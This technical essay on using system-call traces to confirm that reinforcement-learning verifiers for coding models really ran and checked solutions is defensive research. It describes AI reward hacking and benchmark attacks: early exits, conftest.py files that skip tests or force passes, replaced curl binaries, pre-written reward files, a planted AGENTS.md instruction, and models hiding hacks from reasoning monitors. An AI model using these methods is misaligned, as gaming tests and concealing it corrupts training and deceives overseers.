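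OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the training of a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model received partly written code repositories and had to make all the unit tests pass. During training, it discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments. Each time, the rate of hacking rose steeply, then fell after staff noticed the hack and fixed the bugs that allowed it. GPT-4o, which monitored the training, also caught the hacks, far more reliably when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

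OpenAI's post doesn't name the two hacks, but one of its examples is a plan to skip every test. Other sources give more detailed evidence of early exits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) still lists exiting early with a success status as a known way to hack the reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* shows models learning to do it. The researchers trained four open models on documents about how testing environments work, then used reinforcement learning on 1,461 programming tasks with a pytest verifier that they knew to be exploitable. All four models learned to hack it, and exiting early became the dominant method in two of them, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper follows a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which it credits with showing that reinforcement learning can bring out such hacks from what a model already knows about its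 testing environment.

The teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is open to this hack. Its verifier writes the solution and the tests to a new temporary directory, which rules out old reports, and then relies on pytest's exit code. Suppose the test file imports a solution that begins with `os._exit(0)`. An invented and shortened trace would look like this:

```
1  5101 clone(...) = 5102
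2  5102 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python", "-m", "pytest", ...], ...) = 0
3  5102 openat(..., "test_solution.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
4  5102 openat(..., "solution.py", O_RDONLY) = 4
5  5102 read(4</tmp/x/solution.py>, "import os\nos._exit(0)\n", 4096) = 22
6  5102 exit_group(0) = ?
```

The load is present and the exit code is correct, so a check for only those two would pass. But pytest's report is missing. In an honest run, it would appear between lines 5 and 6 and include a line such as "1 passed". The example's verifier captures this output but uses only the exit code. The hack would fail in `grade.py` anyway, because `solution.py` runs in its own process and could end only that process.

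A more sophisticated solution could write a false report before exiting. If it runs inside pytest's process, the report comes from the expected process at the expected time, so the rule accepts it. A solution running in that process could also replace the test functions in memory, which requires no system call.

The skipping hack in OpenAI's example uses a few lines in `conftest.py` to define a function that pytest calls before each test and that skips the test. According to the *Exit codes* page of pytest's documentation, pytest exits with code 0 when it collected all the tests and they passed, and with code 5 when it collected none. Skipped tests still count as collected, so code 5 doesn't apply, and in practice a run that skips every test exits with code 0.

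Whether the rule detects this depends on how the tests call the solution. In `grade.py`, the test function starts `solution.py`, so if the function is skipped, `solution.py` never starts. But many test files import the solution in their first lines, which pytest runs while collecting tests, before it skips any. The trace then shows pytest opening `solution.py`, writing a report and exiting with code 0, just as in an honest run. The remaining signs are the added `conftest.py` and the word "skipped" in the report.

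Traces have an advantage over monitors that read a model's reasoning, because an early exit produces the same system calls whatever the model writes about it. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to hack, the model still hacked, though less often, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy*, the two models that favoured early exits hid or disguised nearly all of their hacks in their written reasoning.

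### Cached bytecode

Python compiles source code into bytecode, a simpler form that the interpreter can run, and stores the bytecode of imported modules in `.pyc` files in a `__pycache__` directory. The next import can load the `.pyc` file without reading the source. The rule would then raise a false alarm because no process opened and read `solution.py`.

`grade.py` doesn't have this problem. Real Python's *What Is the \_\_pycache\_\_ Folder in Python?* explains that the cache applies only to modules that a program imports, not to scripts run directly. A participant in *Rules on bytecode generation*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, adds that `python3.13 my_code.py` never tries to read the cached version, however recent it is.

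For imported solutions, the cache can also cause wrong rewards. By default, Python decides whether a `.pyc` file is current by comparing the source file's size and modification time with the values stored in the `.pyc`, where the time is in whole seconds. *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds*, an entry on Python's bug tracker, describes how Python can load old bytecode if the source changes again within the same second. Suppose a trainer writes one attempt after another to the same `solution.py`. The first sorts in ascending order. The second differs only in having `>` in place of `<`, so it sorts in descending order but has the same file size. If both are written within the same second, the verifier may run the first attempt's code twice and give the second attempt a reward it didn't earn.

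The model could also plant bytecode. Python never checks one kind of `.pyc` file against its source. The documentation for Python's compiling module, *py compile*, recommends this kind only where another system keeps the files up to date. If the model planted such a file, the submitted source could look harmless while Python ran something else.

The easiest fix is to delete every cache directory before grading, so that Python has to read the source. If that's impractical, the rule can accept a `.pyc` file when the trace shows that a descendant of the verifier wrote it in the same episode after reading the submitted source, and that no other process changed it afterwards.

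### Code without a file, and workers that stay alive

Some verifiers never write the solution to disk, so there is no file event for it. They pass it to Python as a string with `python3 -c`, send it through a pipe, or hand it to a running Python process that calls `exec()` on it.

If the verifier passes the code with `-c`, the code appears in the arguments of `execve`, although strace shortens long arguments. If the verifier sends it through a pipe, the code appears in the `read` calls, and the tracer can reassemble it and compute a digest. If the verifier's own process already holds the code as a string and runs it with `exec()`, no system call shows when the code starts to run. The verifier could log a digest of the string just before running it, but then the evidence comes from the program under investigation. Writing the code to a file and running it in a new process is slower, but it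 leaves a record in the system-call trace.

Starting Python for every attempt takes time, so a trainer may keep worker processes alive and send them one solution after another. These workers start before the episode, so they aren't descendants of its verifier process, and an honest run would fail the rule. Reuse can also cause a real error, because Python keeps imported modules in memory, as Real Python notes, and a second import of the same name returns the module already there. A worker that imports `solution` in two consecutive episodes can therefore test the old solution in the second. The second episode's trace would contain no read of the new file, and the rule would correctly flag it.

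As a compromise, the worker can load Python and the test libraries once and then create a child process for each attempt. The child starts with the libraries in memory but without any earlier solution. Its creation and exit also mark the beginning and end of the attempt in the trace.

### Old verdicts and random values

A trainer can also save time by storing verdicts. If the model submits the same program twice, the verifier returns the first result. For the second submission, the trace shows `grade.py` reading the stored result and starting no other process, so the rule fails.

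Using a stored verdict doesn't alone make the reward wrong, since the check happened in an earlier episode. The verdict should refer to that episode's trace, which must satisfy the rule. Without this link, a stored verdict is hard to tell from a leftover or a forgery. It should also be filed under the digests of both the solution and the grader files, so that the old result isn't reused after a test is corrected. Zheng and colleagues classify any reliance on state from a previous run as contamination. The verifier in *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records a reward file that existed before grading as suspicious, and takes the grade from the grader's own output instead of from a file the agent could change.

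A random value for each episode gives more direct evidence that a result is new. The verifier draws the value after the model submits its program and makes the correct output depend on it. For the sorting task, `grade.py` could add random numbers to the list and compute the right answer itself. An `out.txt` left over from an earlier episode would then be wrong. If the output has to reproduce k random bits, an answer prepared in advance is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about 5 in 10²⁰ for 64 bits.

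Zeng and colleagues use this idea in tasks that ask agents to make a library faster. Their verifiers generate inputs at grading time and use different ones to measure correctness and speed. One submission still cheated by storing the output for each input and returning it when the same input was repeated. This made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the input on every timed call. The submission could have kept the stored outputs entirely in memory, and a trace would then have shown nothing unusual.

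Random inputs require a way to compute the right answer for each one, which not every task has. They also show only that the output is new and don't identify the program that produced it. The wrapper around the official Protocol Buffers compiler would have handled random inputs correctly, so the trace is needed to show that a second program produced the output.

### Three tests out of forty

Suppose the tests directory contains 40 tests, but pytest runs only three and all three pass. A leftover setting may have selected only those three, or an added configuration file may have excluded the rest. Pytest loads the solution, writes its report after the three tests and exits with code 0, so the run satisfies the rule.

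If every test starts the solution in a new process, as in `grade.py`, an analyst can count the processes and see that only three of the 40 tests ran it. If the tests import the solution, all 40 can run in one process, and the trace may look much the same whether three tests ran or all 40 did.

The verifier should therefore compare the number of completed tests with a number fixed before training. *Multi-step SWE* gives zero reward if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a framework for generating programming benchmarks, checks that the test runner finished, printed the names of individual tests and covered the intended set. But it accepts skipped tests as a sign of a working environment, since a test may need a graphics processor or a password that the sandbox lacks. That's sensible when building an environment, but a reward needs a stricter rule. The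 approved record for each task should list the tests that may be skipped, and any other skipped test should count as one that didn't run.

The count is reliable only if it comes from the approved test runner. In another attack by Zeng and colleagues, the submission contained a fake version of JUnitCore, the class that runs tests in the Java framework JUnit. The fake reported every test as passing, and it could have reported any number of passes. The digests of the grader files can confirm that the count came from the approved runner.

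A coverage tool records which lines of a program ran, so it can show whether a solution was executed or only imported, which system calls can't. If a test only imports a sorting function, the line that defines the function counts as covered but the lines inside it don't. Measuring coverage slows the tests down, and a solution in the same process may be able to falsify the coverage data. The data also doesn't show whether the test compared the function's result with the right answer.

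## Evidence that the verifier read the solution's outputs

Even after the verifier has run the solution, the test process may read a file left by an earlier attempt, or read the right file without using its contents. To rule out both problems, an analyst has to trace the output from the solution to the test, and from the test to the reward.

### From write to read

For the sorting task, the claim that pytest read the solution's output has four parts, which form a chain:

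1. A process running `solution.py` wrote certain bytes to `out.txt` during the episode.
2. The test process later read those bytes from the same file.
3. No other process wrote to the file in between.
4. The test process also read the right answer from `expected.txt` before it wrote its report.

Here is an invented excerpt from an honest run, with strace's `-v` option switched on so that the inodes appear:

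```
 1  4103 openat(..., "out.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 4
 2  4103 fstat(4</work/out.txt>, {st_ino=7741, st_size=0, ...}) = 0
 3  4103 write(4</work/out.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 10) = 10
 4  4102 openat(..., "out.txt", O_RDONLY) = 5
 5  4102 fstat(5</work/out.txt>, {st_ino=7741, st_size=10, ...}) = 0
 6  4102 read(5</work/out.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 4096) = 10
 7  4102 read(5</work/out.txt>, "", 4096) = 0
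 8  4102 openat(..., "expected.txt", O_RDONLY) = 6
 9  4102 read(6</work/expected.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 4096) = 10
10  4102 write(7</work/report.json>, "{\"passed\": 1, ...}", 26) = 26
```

Process 4103 is the solution and 4102 is pytest. Lines 2 and 5 both show inode 7741, so the two processes opened the same file, provided the device numbers also match and the file wasn't deleted in between. Linux can reuse a deleted file's inode number. Pytest's second read returned 0, which marks the end of the file, so pytest read all 10 bytes that the solution wrote. If it had stopped after four bytes, it could have compared only the first two numbers.

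To show that no other process wrote to `out.txt`, the analyst needs a trace of every process in the sandbox. The analyst searches it for writes to inode 7741 between lines 3 and 6. Searching only for opens could miss a background process that opened the file earlier and kept the descriptor.

The trace must separately show that pytest was the last process to write `report.json` before `grade.py` read it, because an agent may be able to write a results file itself. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the agent and the verifier take turns in the same sandbox, and a program called Harbor reads the score from a reward file. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool called BenchJack for finding flaws in benchmarks, describes an agent that writes a winning reward file in advance. If the verifier's script then stops early,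 Harbor reads the agent's score. A trace would show that the last write to that file came from a process that ran before the verifier started.

Any write to `expected.txt` during the episode is suspicious, and so is a read by a process on the solution's side. *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem* (Wang, 2026) points out that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, kept the answers to all 812 tasks in a file that the agent could open. If an agent copies an answer from such a file into its output, the trace from that write to the reward looks normal, and only the earlier read of the answers reveals the copying.

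### An output left over from an earlier episode

Suppose a trainer reuses one directory for several attempts at the sorting task. The first attempt is correct and leaves its `out.txt` behind. The second has a bug and writes its list to `output.txt` by mistake:

```
1  4203 write(4</work/output.txt>, "8 5 3 2 1\n", 10) = 10
2  4203 exit_group(0) = ?
3  4202 openat(..., "out.txt", O_RDONLY) = 5
4  4202 read(5</work/out.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 4096) = 10
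5  4202 openat(..., "expected.txt", O_RDONLY) = 6
6  4202 read(6</work/expected.txt>, "1 2 3 5 8\n", 4096) = 10
7  4202 write(7</work/report.json>, "{\"passed\": 1, ...}", 26) = 26
```

The second attempt gets a 1, although it sorted the list in the wrong order and saved it under the wrong name. It satisfies the rule for execution, and pytest made a real comparison. Only a write to `out.txt` by process 4203 is missing.

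If the output file was left over from before the episode, `fstat` would also return a modification time earlier than the episode's start. This is useful confirmation but poor evidence by itself, because a program can set the modification time to any value. It is better to give every episode an empty directory, or to delete the expected output files before the solution starts and keep the deletion in the trace.

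### Files, pipes, sockets and memory

Many verifiers get the solution's answer from printed output, a network connection or memory instead of an output file. The amount of evidence in the trace depends on the channel.

| Channel | What the trace shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | The transfer, with process, byte count and order | Changes that a process makes through a memory mapping |
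| Pipe | The transfer | Little, if the tracer also records calls such as `splice` that move data without a `read` |
| Socket | The transfer, if the tracer records network calls | The contents if the connection is encrypted, and the sender's side if it is on another machine |
| Memory-mapped file | Only the set-up | Whether and when a process read or changed the contents |
| Shared memory | Only the set-up | Which process wrote what, and when |
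| Variables inside one process | Nothing | The whole transfer |

A test usually captures a program's printed output through a pipe. strace's `-y` option shows the same number for both ends of the pipe, such as `pipe:[88213]`, so an analyst can match the solution's `write` with pytest's `read`. A new pipe starts empty, so the data pytest reads can't be left over from an earlier run unless a long-lived worker reuses the pipe.

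Programs that communicate over sockets often use `sendto` and `recvfrom` instead of `write` and `read`, so the strace command recommended earlier would need `%network` added to its list. TCP, the protocol behind most network connections, may also split or merge messages, so the byte counts of individual calls at the two ends may differ even though the totals match.

Some verifiers run as a network service and receive everything in one request. NVIDIA's documentation for a workplace-assistant training environment shows one whose function takes the model's response and the right answer from the request, compares them in memory and returns the reward. This verifier has no answer file, so a rule that requires it to open one would flag every honest episode. The rule has to check that the verifier received the request.

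If the verifier memory-maps a file, the trace contains only the `openat` and `mmap` calls. The first access to a page of the file may cause a page fault, where the kernel supplies the data, and an eBPF program can record that fault. Later accesses to the page leave no record. Writes through a mapping are also missing from the system-call trace, so if another process has a writable shared mapping of `out.txt`, the analyst cannot claim that the solution was the only writer.

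When a solution and its test share memory, the trace shows both processes attaching the same block, but not the solution writing to it or the test reading from it. Old results in shared memory are especially hard to notice. Wang cites a case from KernelBench, where models write programs for graphics processors (GPUs). A submission requested an uninitialised block of GPU memory that still held the reference answer, and it got full marks without computing anything. A system-call trace could show the submission's calls to the graphics driver, but not where the numbers came from.

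A team that wants this evidence can run the solution in its own process and have it pass its answer to the test through a file or pipe. If the test fetches the answer with ordinary `read` calls, the whole transfer appears in the trace.

### Read, compared and counted

It is tempting to argue that the verifier read the output and the key, and therefore checked the answer. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

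1. The verifier read the output that the solution produced in this episode.
2. The verifier read the approved right answer.
3. It compared the two, completely and by a rule that suits the task.
4. The result of the comparison determined the reward.

The conclusion is that the reward reflects whether the answer was right. A trace can support both premises about reading, though it needs digests to show that the answer was the approved one. It can't support the premise about the comparison, because the comparison takes place in memory. It only partly supports the last premise, because although pytest wrote the report and `grade.py` read it before sending a 1, the same calls would appear if pytest had written "passed" regardless of the result.

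Real verifiers have failed at each of these later steps. Wang describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that requires a fast calculation written in C. One test checks that the compiled file contains two functions with the right names but never calls them. The other tests call a Python wrapper, which can do the calculation without those functions, so dummy functions that return 0.0 pass. The trace would show Python opening and mapping the compiled file, but it would not show that the tests never used the compiled functions' results.

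WebArena does compare the submitted answer with the correct one, but for many tasks it accepts any submission that contains the correct answer. Wang and colleagues submitted a single reply listing every number from 0 to 999 along with "yes", "no", "true" and "false", and it passed on the tasks whose answer was one of these.

In MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, the fault comes after the comparison. An error handler around the scoring function returns an empty score if scoring fails, and the later code doesn't treat an empty score as a failure. A trace might happen to reveal the error, because the handler also logs a warning, which requires a system call.

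A verifier may ignore an input by design. NVIDIA's function collects the model's text messages into a list but scores only its tool calls, which fits a task about taking the right actions. But its trace would look the same if the designers had forgotten to score the text.

### FieldWorkArena

The clearest reported case of a verifier that did not check the answer is FieldWorkArena, a benchmark from Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University. Agents answer questions about images, videos and manuals from factories, warehouses and shops, such as whether a worker is wearing a safety vest. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited agent benchmarks in 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored about 100% on six of eight without solving a task.

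*Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here's What Still Holds Up*, a newsletter article on the audit, reports that sending `{}`, an empty data structure, passed all 890 FieldWorkArena tasks because the validator never checked submissions against the right answers. Wang's own post lists FieldWorkArena among 13 audited benchmarks and rates all of them a critical risk, but its worked examples come from other benchmarks.

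This seems at first to conflict with the benchmark's paper, *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki et al., 2025), which describes an evaluation program that compares each run's log with the right answers. The benchmark probably has two checks: the validator runs at the end of each task and decides whether the agent succeeded, and the evaluation program runs later on saved logs and produces the published scores.

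The public code repository fits this reading. The instructions in an earlier version of Fujitsu Research's *FieldWorkArena* list folders for documents, images and videos in the downloaded data, but none for answers, and tell users to email their results. A later version records the addition, on 22 April 2026, of an evaluation script that takes the path to the answers as an argument. This was about three weeks after Wang's post. Takahashi and colleagues also define each task by its input data, question and output format, with no mention of an answer.

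The validator probably never opened the reference answers, because they don't seem to have been in the package it ran from. This is an inference from the paper and the instructions, neither of which describes the validator's code. If that inference is right, a trace would have exposed the fault. On the first task, even with an honest agent, the validator would have broken a rule requiring it to obtain the right answer before returning a 1. If the answers had been in the same file as the questions, the validator would have had to open that file anyway, and the trace would have looked normal.

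A trace would be much less useful for the evaluation program, which reads both the logs and the answers and uses a language model to judge whether they match. Takahashi and colleagues found that the model often accepted wrong answers, though it seldom rejected right ones. If the model runs on another company's servers, the trace shows only encrypted traffic to and from it.

The paper's scoring formula gives another example of a fault that no trace would reveal. For questions about time, the numerical part of the score appears as

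Sₙ = T_d / T_th, with T_d = |T_gt − T_est|

where T_gt is the right time, T_est is the agent's estimate and T_th is a threshold set at 60. An estimate that is off by 45 would score 0.75, and a perfect one would score 0. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the matching formula for distances subtracts the error from 1. But a program that contained the misprinted line would read the same files in the same order as a correct one.

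The validator matters more for training than the evaluation program because it returns its result at the end of the episode, when the trainer needs a reward.

### Submitting a known wrong answer

An easy experiment provides much of the information missing from the trace. The team submits an answer it knows is wrong and checks whether the reward changes. If the reward stays at 1, either the verifier didn't compare the answer properly or the comparison didn't affect the reward.

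Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes the simplest form of this test, which is to run an agent that gives empty responses on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw. This would have caught the reported fault in FieldWorkArena without a tracer. However, a score above zero is not always a flaw, because an empty response may be correct for a task such as listing the safety violations in a picture that shows none.

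The experiment also needs a known correct answer, since a verifier that rejects everything would also give the wrong answer a 0. *WorkArena++* (2024) explains that its predecessor, WorkArena, supplied each task with a validator and an oracle (a known correct solution). Fujitsu Research built FieldWorkArena with reference to WorkArena's code. An oracle alone wouldn't have revealed the fault, because a validator that accepts everything also accepts the oracle.

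For `grade.py`, four runs in a separate copy of the sandbox test both inputs to the comparison:

| `out.txt` | `expected.txt` | Reward from a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right list | Right list | 1 |
| Wrong list | Right list | 0 |
| Right list | Wrong list | 0 |
| Wrong list | The same wrong list | 1 |

The last two runs show whether the reward depends on `expected.txt`. A verifier that opens the file but uses an answer hard-coded elsewhere would return 1 in the third run and 0 in the fourth.

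A deliberately wrong answer won't expose a faulty verifier if the error is in the part the verifier checks. In the demonstration by Moya and colleagues, the verifier checked only the last two digits of a sequence, so it would have rejected a probe with a wrong final digit and appeared sound. Several probes with errors in different places are safer. If a verifier checks only a fraction f of the positions in an output, and each of k probes has one error at a random position, the verifier rejects all of them with probability fᵏ. For a verifier that checks half the output, five probes reduce the chance of missing the fault to about 3%.

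Five probes take fewer verifier runs than a single training step in which the trainer collects eight attempts per task. Teams can repeat the probes during training to catch faults that appear later, as long as they exclude the probe rewards from the model's updates.

Probes provide little evidence about any particular episode, because the team usually runs them in a clean sandbox with harmless code. They can still show whether the verifier grades output left by an earlier run. To test this, the team runs the correct solution first and then, in the same directory, a program that exits normally without writing anything. If `grade.py` returns 1 for the second program, it has graded the first one's `out.txt`.

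## Which files the verifier loaded

`grade.py` names one test file, but running that test loads hundreds of others. The kernel maps the Python interpreter and its shared libraries into memory. Python reads its standard library and any start-up files that installed packages have added. Pytest looks for a configuration file, imports its plugins and loads each `conftest.py` it finds between the project's top directory and the test. If the test calls a command-line tool, the system searches a list of directories for a program of that name. Code in any of these files can change the result, so a verifier can run an unmodified `test_sort.py` and still return 1 because another file disabled a check.

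A list drawn up in advance is a poor guide to what a program loads. In *Using Automated Dependency Analysis To Generate Representation Information*, Jackson (2018) traced document viewers to learn which fonts an archive has to preserve. One PDF listed Times New Roman among its fonts, but Adobe Reader never opened that font because no visible text used it. On Linux, Adobe Reader drew the text with a font file from its own package, which the PDF didn't mention. Only the trace revealed these two discrepancies.

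### From trace lines to a list of files

The following lines are an invented example of strace output with the `-y` option. In this version of the sorting task, `tests` is a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path.

```
1  4102 newfstatat(..., "/work/pytest.ini", ...) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
2  4102 openat(..., "/work/pyproject.toml", O_RDONLY) = 3</work/pyproject.toml>
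3  4102 openat(..., "/work/conftest.py", O_RDONLY) = 3</work/conftest.py>
4  4102 openat(..., "tests/test_sort.py", O_RDONLY) = 3</grader/v7/test_sort.py>
5  4103 execve("/usr/local/bin/python3", ["python3", "solution.py"], ...) = -1 ENOENT (...)
6  4103 execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "solution.py"], ...) = 0
7  4103 openat(..., "solution.py", O_RDONLY) = 3</work/solution.py>
```

The list starts with every file that `grade.py` or one of its descendant processes successfully opened for reading or executed. Process 4103 counts as part of the verifier until line 7, where it opens the candidate solution. Whatever it opens later belongs in a separate list, because the task may allow the solution to read many kinds of files. If pytest imports the solution into its own process, an analyst can't separate the two lists.

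A relative path such as `tests/test_sort.py` depends on the process's current directory, which a child process inherits and `chdir` changes. In line 4, the returned path already accounts for the current directory and any symbolic link, because the kernel reports the path of the file the descriptor refers to. `execve` returns no descriptor, so the tracer has to follow links itself when it records the call. On many systems, for example, `/usr/bin/python3` is a link to a particular version of the interpreter.

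Mounts can make the same path lead to different files. Each container has its own view of the file system, so `/work/conftest.py` can be a different file in each sandbox. A process with enough privileges can also mount one file over another, which changes what a path leads to but leaves the original file intact. The list should therefore include each file's sandbox, device number and inode, and the analyst should check the trace for `mount` calls.

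Failed lookups belong in a separate list. The verifier loaded nothing in lines 1 and 5, but both lines show where it would have accepted a file. In Wang and colleagues' attack on FrontierSWE, the agent put a fake Python interpreter in a directory that the system searches before the real interpreter's directory. It also renamed another tool so that the verifier's scripts would fall back on the fake interpreter. A lookup that succeeds in an approved run but fails in this one is a sign that a file was renamed or removed in this way.

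Some loaded files may not appear in the episode's trace. A long-lived worker loads pytest and its libraries before the episode begins, so the analyst has to add those files from the trace of the worker's start. Tools that check a process's open files at intervals can't replace a trace. Jackson tried several on Windows that seemed to work this way, and they reported a slightly different set of files each time and missed files that a program opened only briefly.

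Jackson made the list readable by running a program with and without a document and comparing the results. The equivalent for a verifier is to trace pytest on an empty test in a clean sandbox and compare that trace with the verifier's. Files that appear in both traces belong to Python and pytest, and the rest belong to the task. The shared files still need approval, because an altered interpreter would appear in both traces if the clean sandbox came from the same bad image.

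### Approved, submitted or unexplained

The next step is to compare the list with a manifest, the approved list of grader files with a digest, or fingerprint of the contents, for each. A file counts as approved if it matches the manifest, and as submitted if the task asks the candidate to supply it. Everything else is unexplained. For the trace above, and the output file that pytest reads later, the result might be:

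| Loaded file | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/python3` | Approved | On the manifest |
| `/grader/v7/test_sort.py` | Approved | On the manifest, and reached through the expected link |
| `/work/pyproject.toml` | Approved | Part of the task's starting files |
| `/work/solution.py` | Submitted | The task asks for it |
| `/work/out.txt` | Submitted | The solution's expected output |
| `/work/conftest.py` | Unexplained | Not on the manifest, and the task doesn't ask for it |

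An honest run will produce unexplained files at first, such as temporary files. The analyst can treat them like cached bytecode and approve those that an approved process created after grading began. For system files, Jackson suggests looking up the software package that supplies each one. A library that belongs to no installed package is worth investigating.

### Two attacks from the BenchJack audit

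In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack ten popular agent benchmarks. The tool directs a coding agent, Claude Code in the reported runs, to map how a benchmark computes its scores, then look for eight classes of flaw that the researchers drew from past incidents, and finally build an attack that scores as high as possible without solving the tasks. The attack must use the benchmark's official entry point, leave the benchmark's code alone until the evaluation starts, and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

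BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, and its attacks reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The attacks are stronger evidence than the flaw count, because they ran and returned scores, while the flaws were found and rated by an AI agent. The attacks show what a model could do, but give little evidence of how often models do it in training.

SWE-bench Verified restores its own test files before running them, but it left alone a new pytest configuration file that came with the agent's patch. Pytest loaded the file automatically, and the file changed every test's reported result to a pass, on all 500 tasks. A trace of the grading might contain these lines:

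```
1  6088 execve("/usr/bin/git", ["git", "apply", ...], ...) = 0
2  6088 openat(..., "conftest.py", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0666) = 4</testbed/conftest.py>
3  6095 execve("/usr/bin/git", ["git", "checkout", ...], ...) = 0
4  6095 openat(..., "tests/test_core.py", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0666) = 4</testbed/tests/test_core.py>
5  6102 openat(..., "/testbed/conftest.py", O_RDONLY) = 3</testbed/conftest.py>
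6  6102 openat(..., "/testbed/tests/test_core.py", O_RDONLY) = 3</testbed/tests/test_core.py>
```

A check of the named tests would look for lines 3, 4 and 6, which show no problem, since the benchmark restored the test and pytest read the restored copy. Line 5 reveals the attack, because pytest loaded a file that isn't on the manifest. Line 2 shows that the file arrived with the patch. The name `conftest.py` alone doesn't prove an attack, since many legitimate projects have a file with that name. The change to the results happens in pytest's memory, so the trace contains no further sign of it.

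In Terminal-Bench, the tests run in the container where the agent has just been working. The attack replaced the program that the verifier used to download its test runner, and the replacement installed a false runner that reported success. Wang and colleagues report that this worked on all 241 tasks, though their overview of the benchmarks gives Terminal-Bench 89. In an invented trace that also covers the agent's turn, lines 1 and 2 come from the agent and the rest from the verifier:

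```
1  7015 openat(..., "/usr/bin/curl", O_WRONLY|O_TRUNC) = 3</usr/bin/curl>
2  7015 write(3</usr/bin/curl>, ..., 412) = 412
3  7302 execve("/usr/bin/curl", ["curl", ...], ...) = 0
4  7302 openat(..., "/usr/bin/curl", O_RDONLY) = 3</usr/bin/curl>
5  7309 execve("/root/.local/bin/uvx", ["uvx", ..., "pytest", ...], ...) = 0
```

An honest run would also use every path here, so sorting by path would approve them all. Line 4 is a small clue because the real `curl` is a compiled program that doesn't need to open its own file, but if the replacement is a script, the shell that runs it has to open it. A trace with network calls would provide another clue if the false `curl` never contacted the download server. The strongest evidence is the digest of `/usr/bin/curl`, or the fact that the agent wrote the file in line 2. The false runner in line 5 is harder to judge by digest, because a verifier that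 downloads its tools during grading has no approved copies to compare them with unless it pins their versions beforehand.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, and attacked them again. The patched SWE-bench Verified rejected any submission that contained a file from a list of configuration files. The new attack hid its code in an ordinary module of the software under test and still passed 400 of the 500 tasks. SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, deleted such files only from the project's top directory. Attacks that put configuration files in subdirectories passed 171 of its 731 tasks.

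Both defences list what is forbidden, so an attacker needs only one file that the list omits. Checking the trace against a manifest of allowed files would reveal the configuration files in subdirectories, because they would not be on the manifest. This check would be less effective against the hidden module, because the task involves changing that software and the module would count as part of the submission. The trace would still show the module reading the benchmark's evaluation script, which is unusual because pytest does not need that file.

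### Who wrote the file last

If a trace covers the agent's turn as well as the grading, an analyst can look up the last write to each file before the verifier loaded it. Let t(write) be the time of that write. The load is suspicious if

t(agent starts) ≤ t(write) ≤ t(agent stops)

and the task didn't ask the candidate to supply the file. Both halves of the evidence are necessary, because agents write many files that the verifier never loads. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which the agent tried to edit a build cache and then gave up. The edit never reached the verifier, so it didn't affect the reward.

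Keeping every write from a long agent session takes a lot of space. The alternative is to attach a label to each file when a process writes it. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, present a tool that does this with eBPF. Its purpose is to connect what happens on a computer with the exchange between agent and language model that caused it, even when the effect comes much later and in an unrelated process. It works as follows:

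1. Probes on the encryption library capture the agent's messages to the model before encryption, and the replies after decryption. When the tool recognises a new prompt, it labels the thread that sent it with a number.
2. A child process inherits its parent's label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, the tool stores the label for that file's inode in a table in kernel memory.
4. Any process that later opens or executes the file inherits the label, whether or not it is related to the agent. Labels also travel through network sockets.

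Labels that spread without limit would soon cover much of the system and mean little. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label at each independent prompt and records a link to the old one. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones, and stops labels from passing between sessions, but it logs the transfers it blocks.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent installed an hourly job that opened a remote shell. The system's scheduler, which isn't a descendant of the agent, later ran the job. AgentLoupe's 165 log entries linked the script, its execution and the network connection to the original request. In the second, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and an agent in a later session followed it. The 126 log entries linked the two sessions through the file's inode. A language model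 analysed each trace and correctly described the attack, with stated confidences of 0.95 and 0.90.

They also measured how much the tool slowed down Claude Code on three tasks. The comparison includes AgentSight, an earlier tool that matches system events to model responses afterwards, by process tree, timing and arguments. Each figure is the mean of five runs:

| Task | No tracing | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label inheritance | Full AgentLoupe |
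|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s (+4.5%) | 169.97 s (+1.7%) | 174.65 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s (+2.5%) | 103.49 s (+3.1%) | 108.40 s (+8.0%) |
| Compiling a program | 23.00 s | 23.40 s (+1.7%) | 22.97 s (−0.1%) | 24.78 s (+7.7%) |

Of the three, compiling is the most like a verifier's work because it involves many files and little waiting for a model. Nearly all of the 7.7% for compiling comes from passing labels on. With five runs and no reported spread, differences of a percent or two may be noise.

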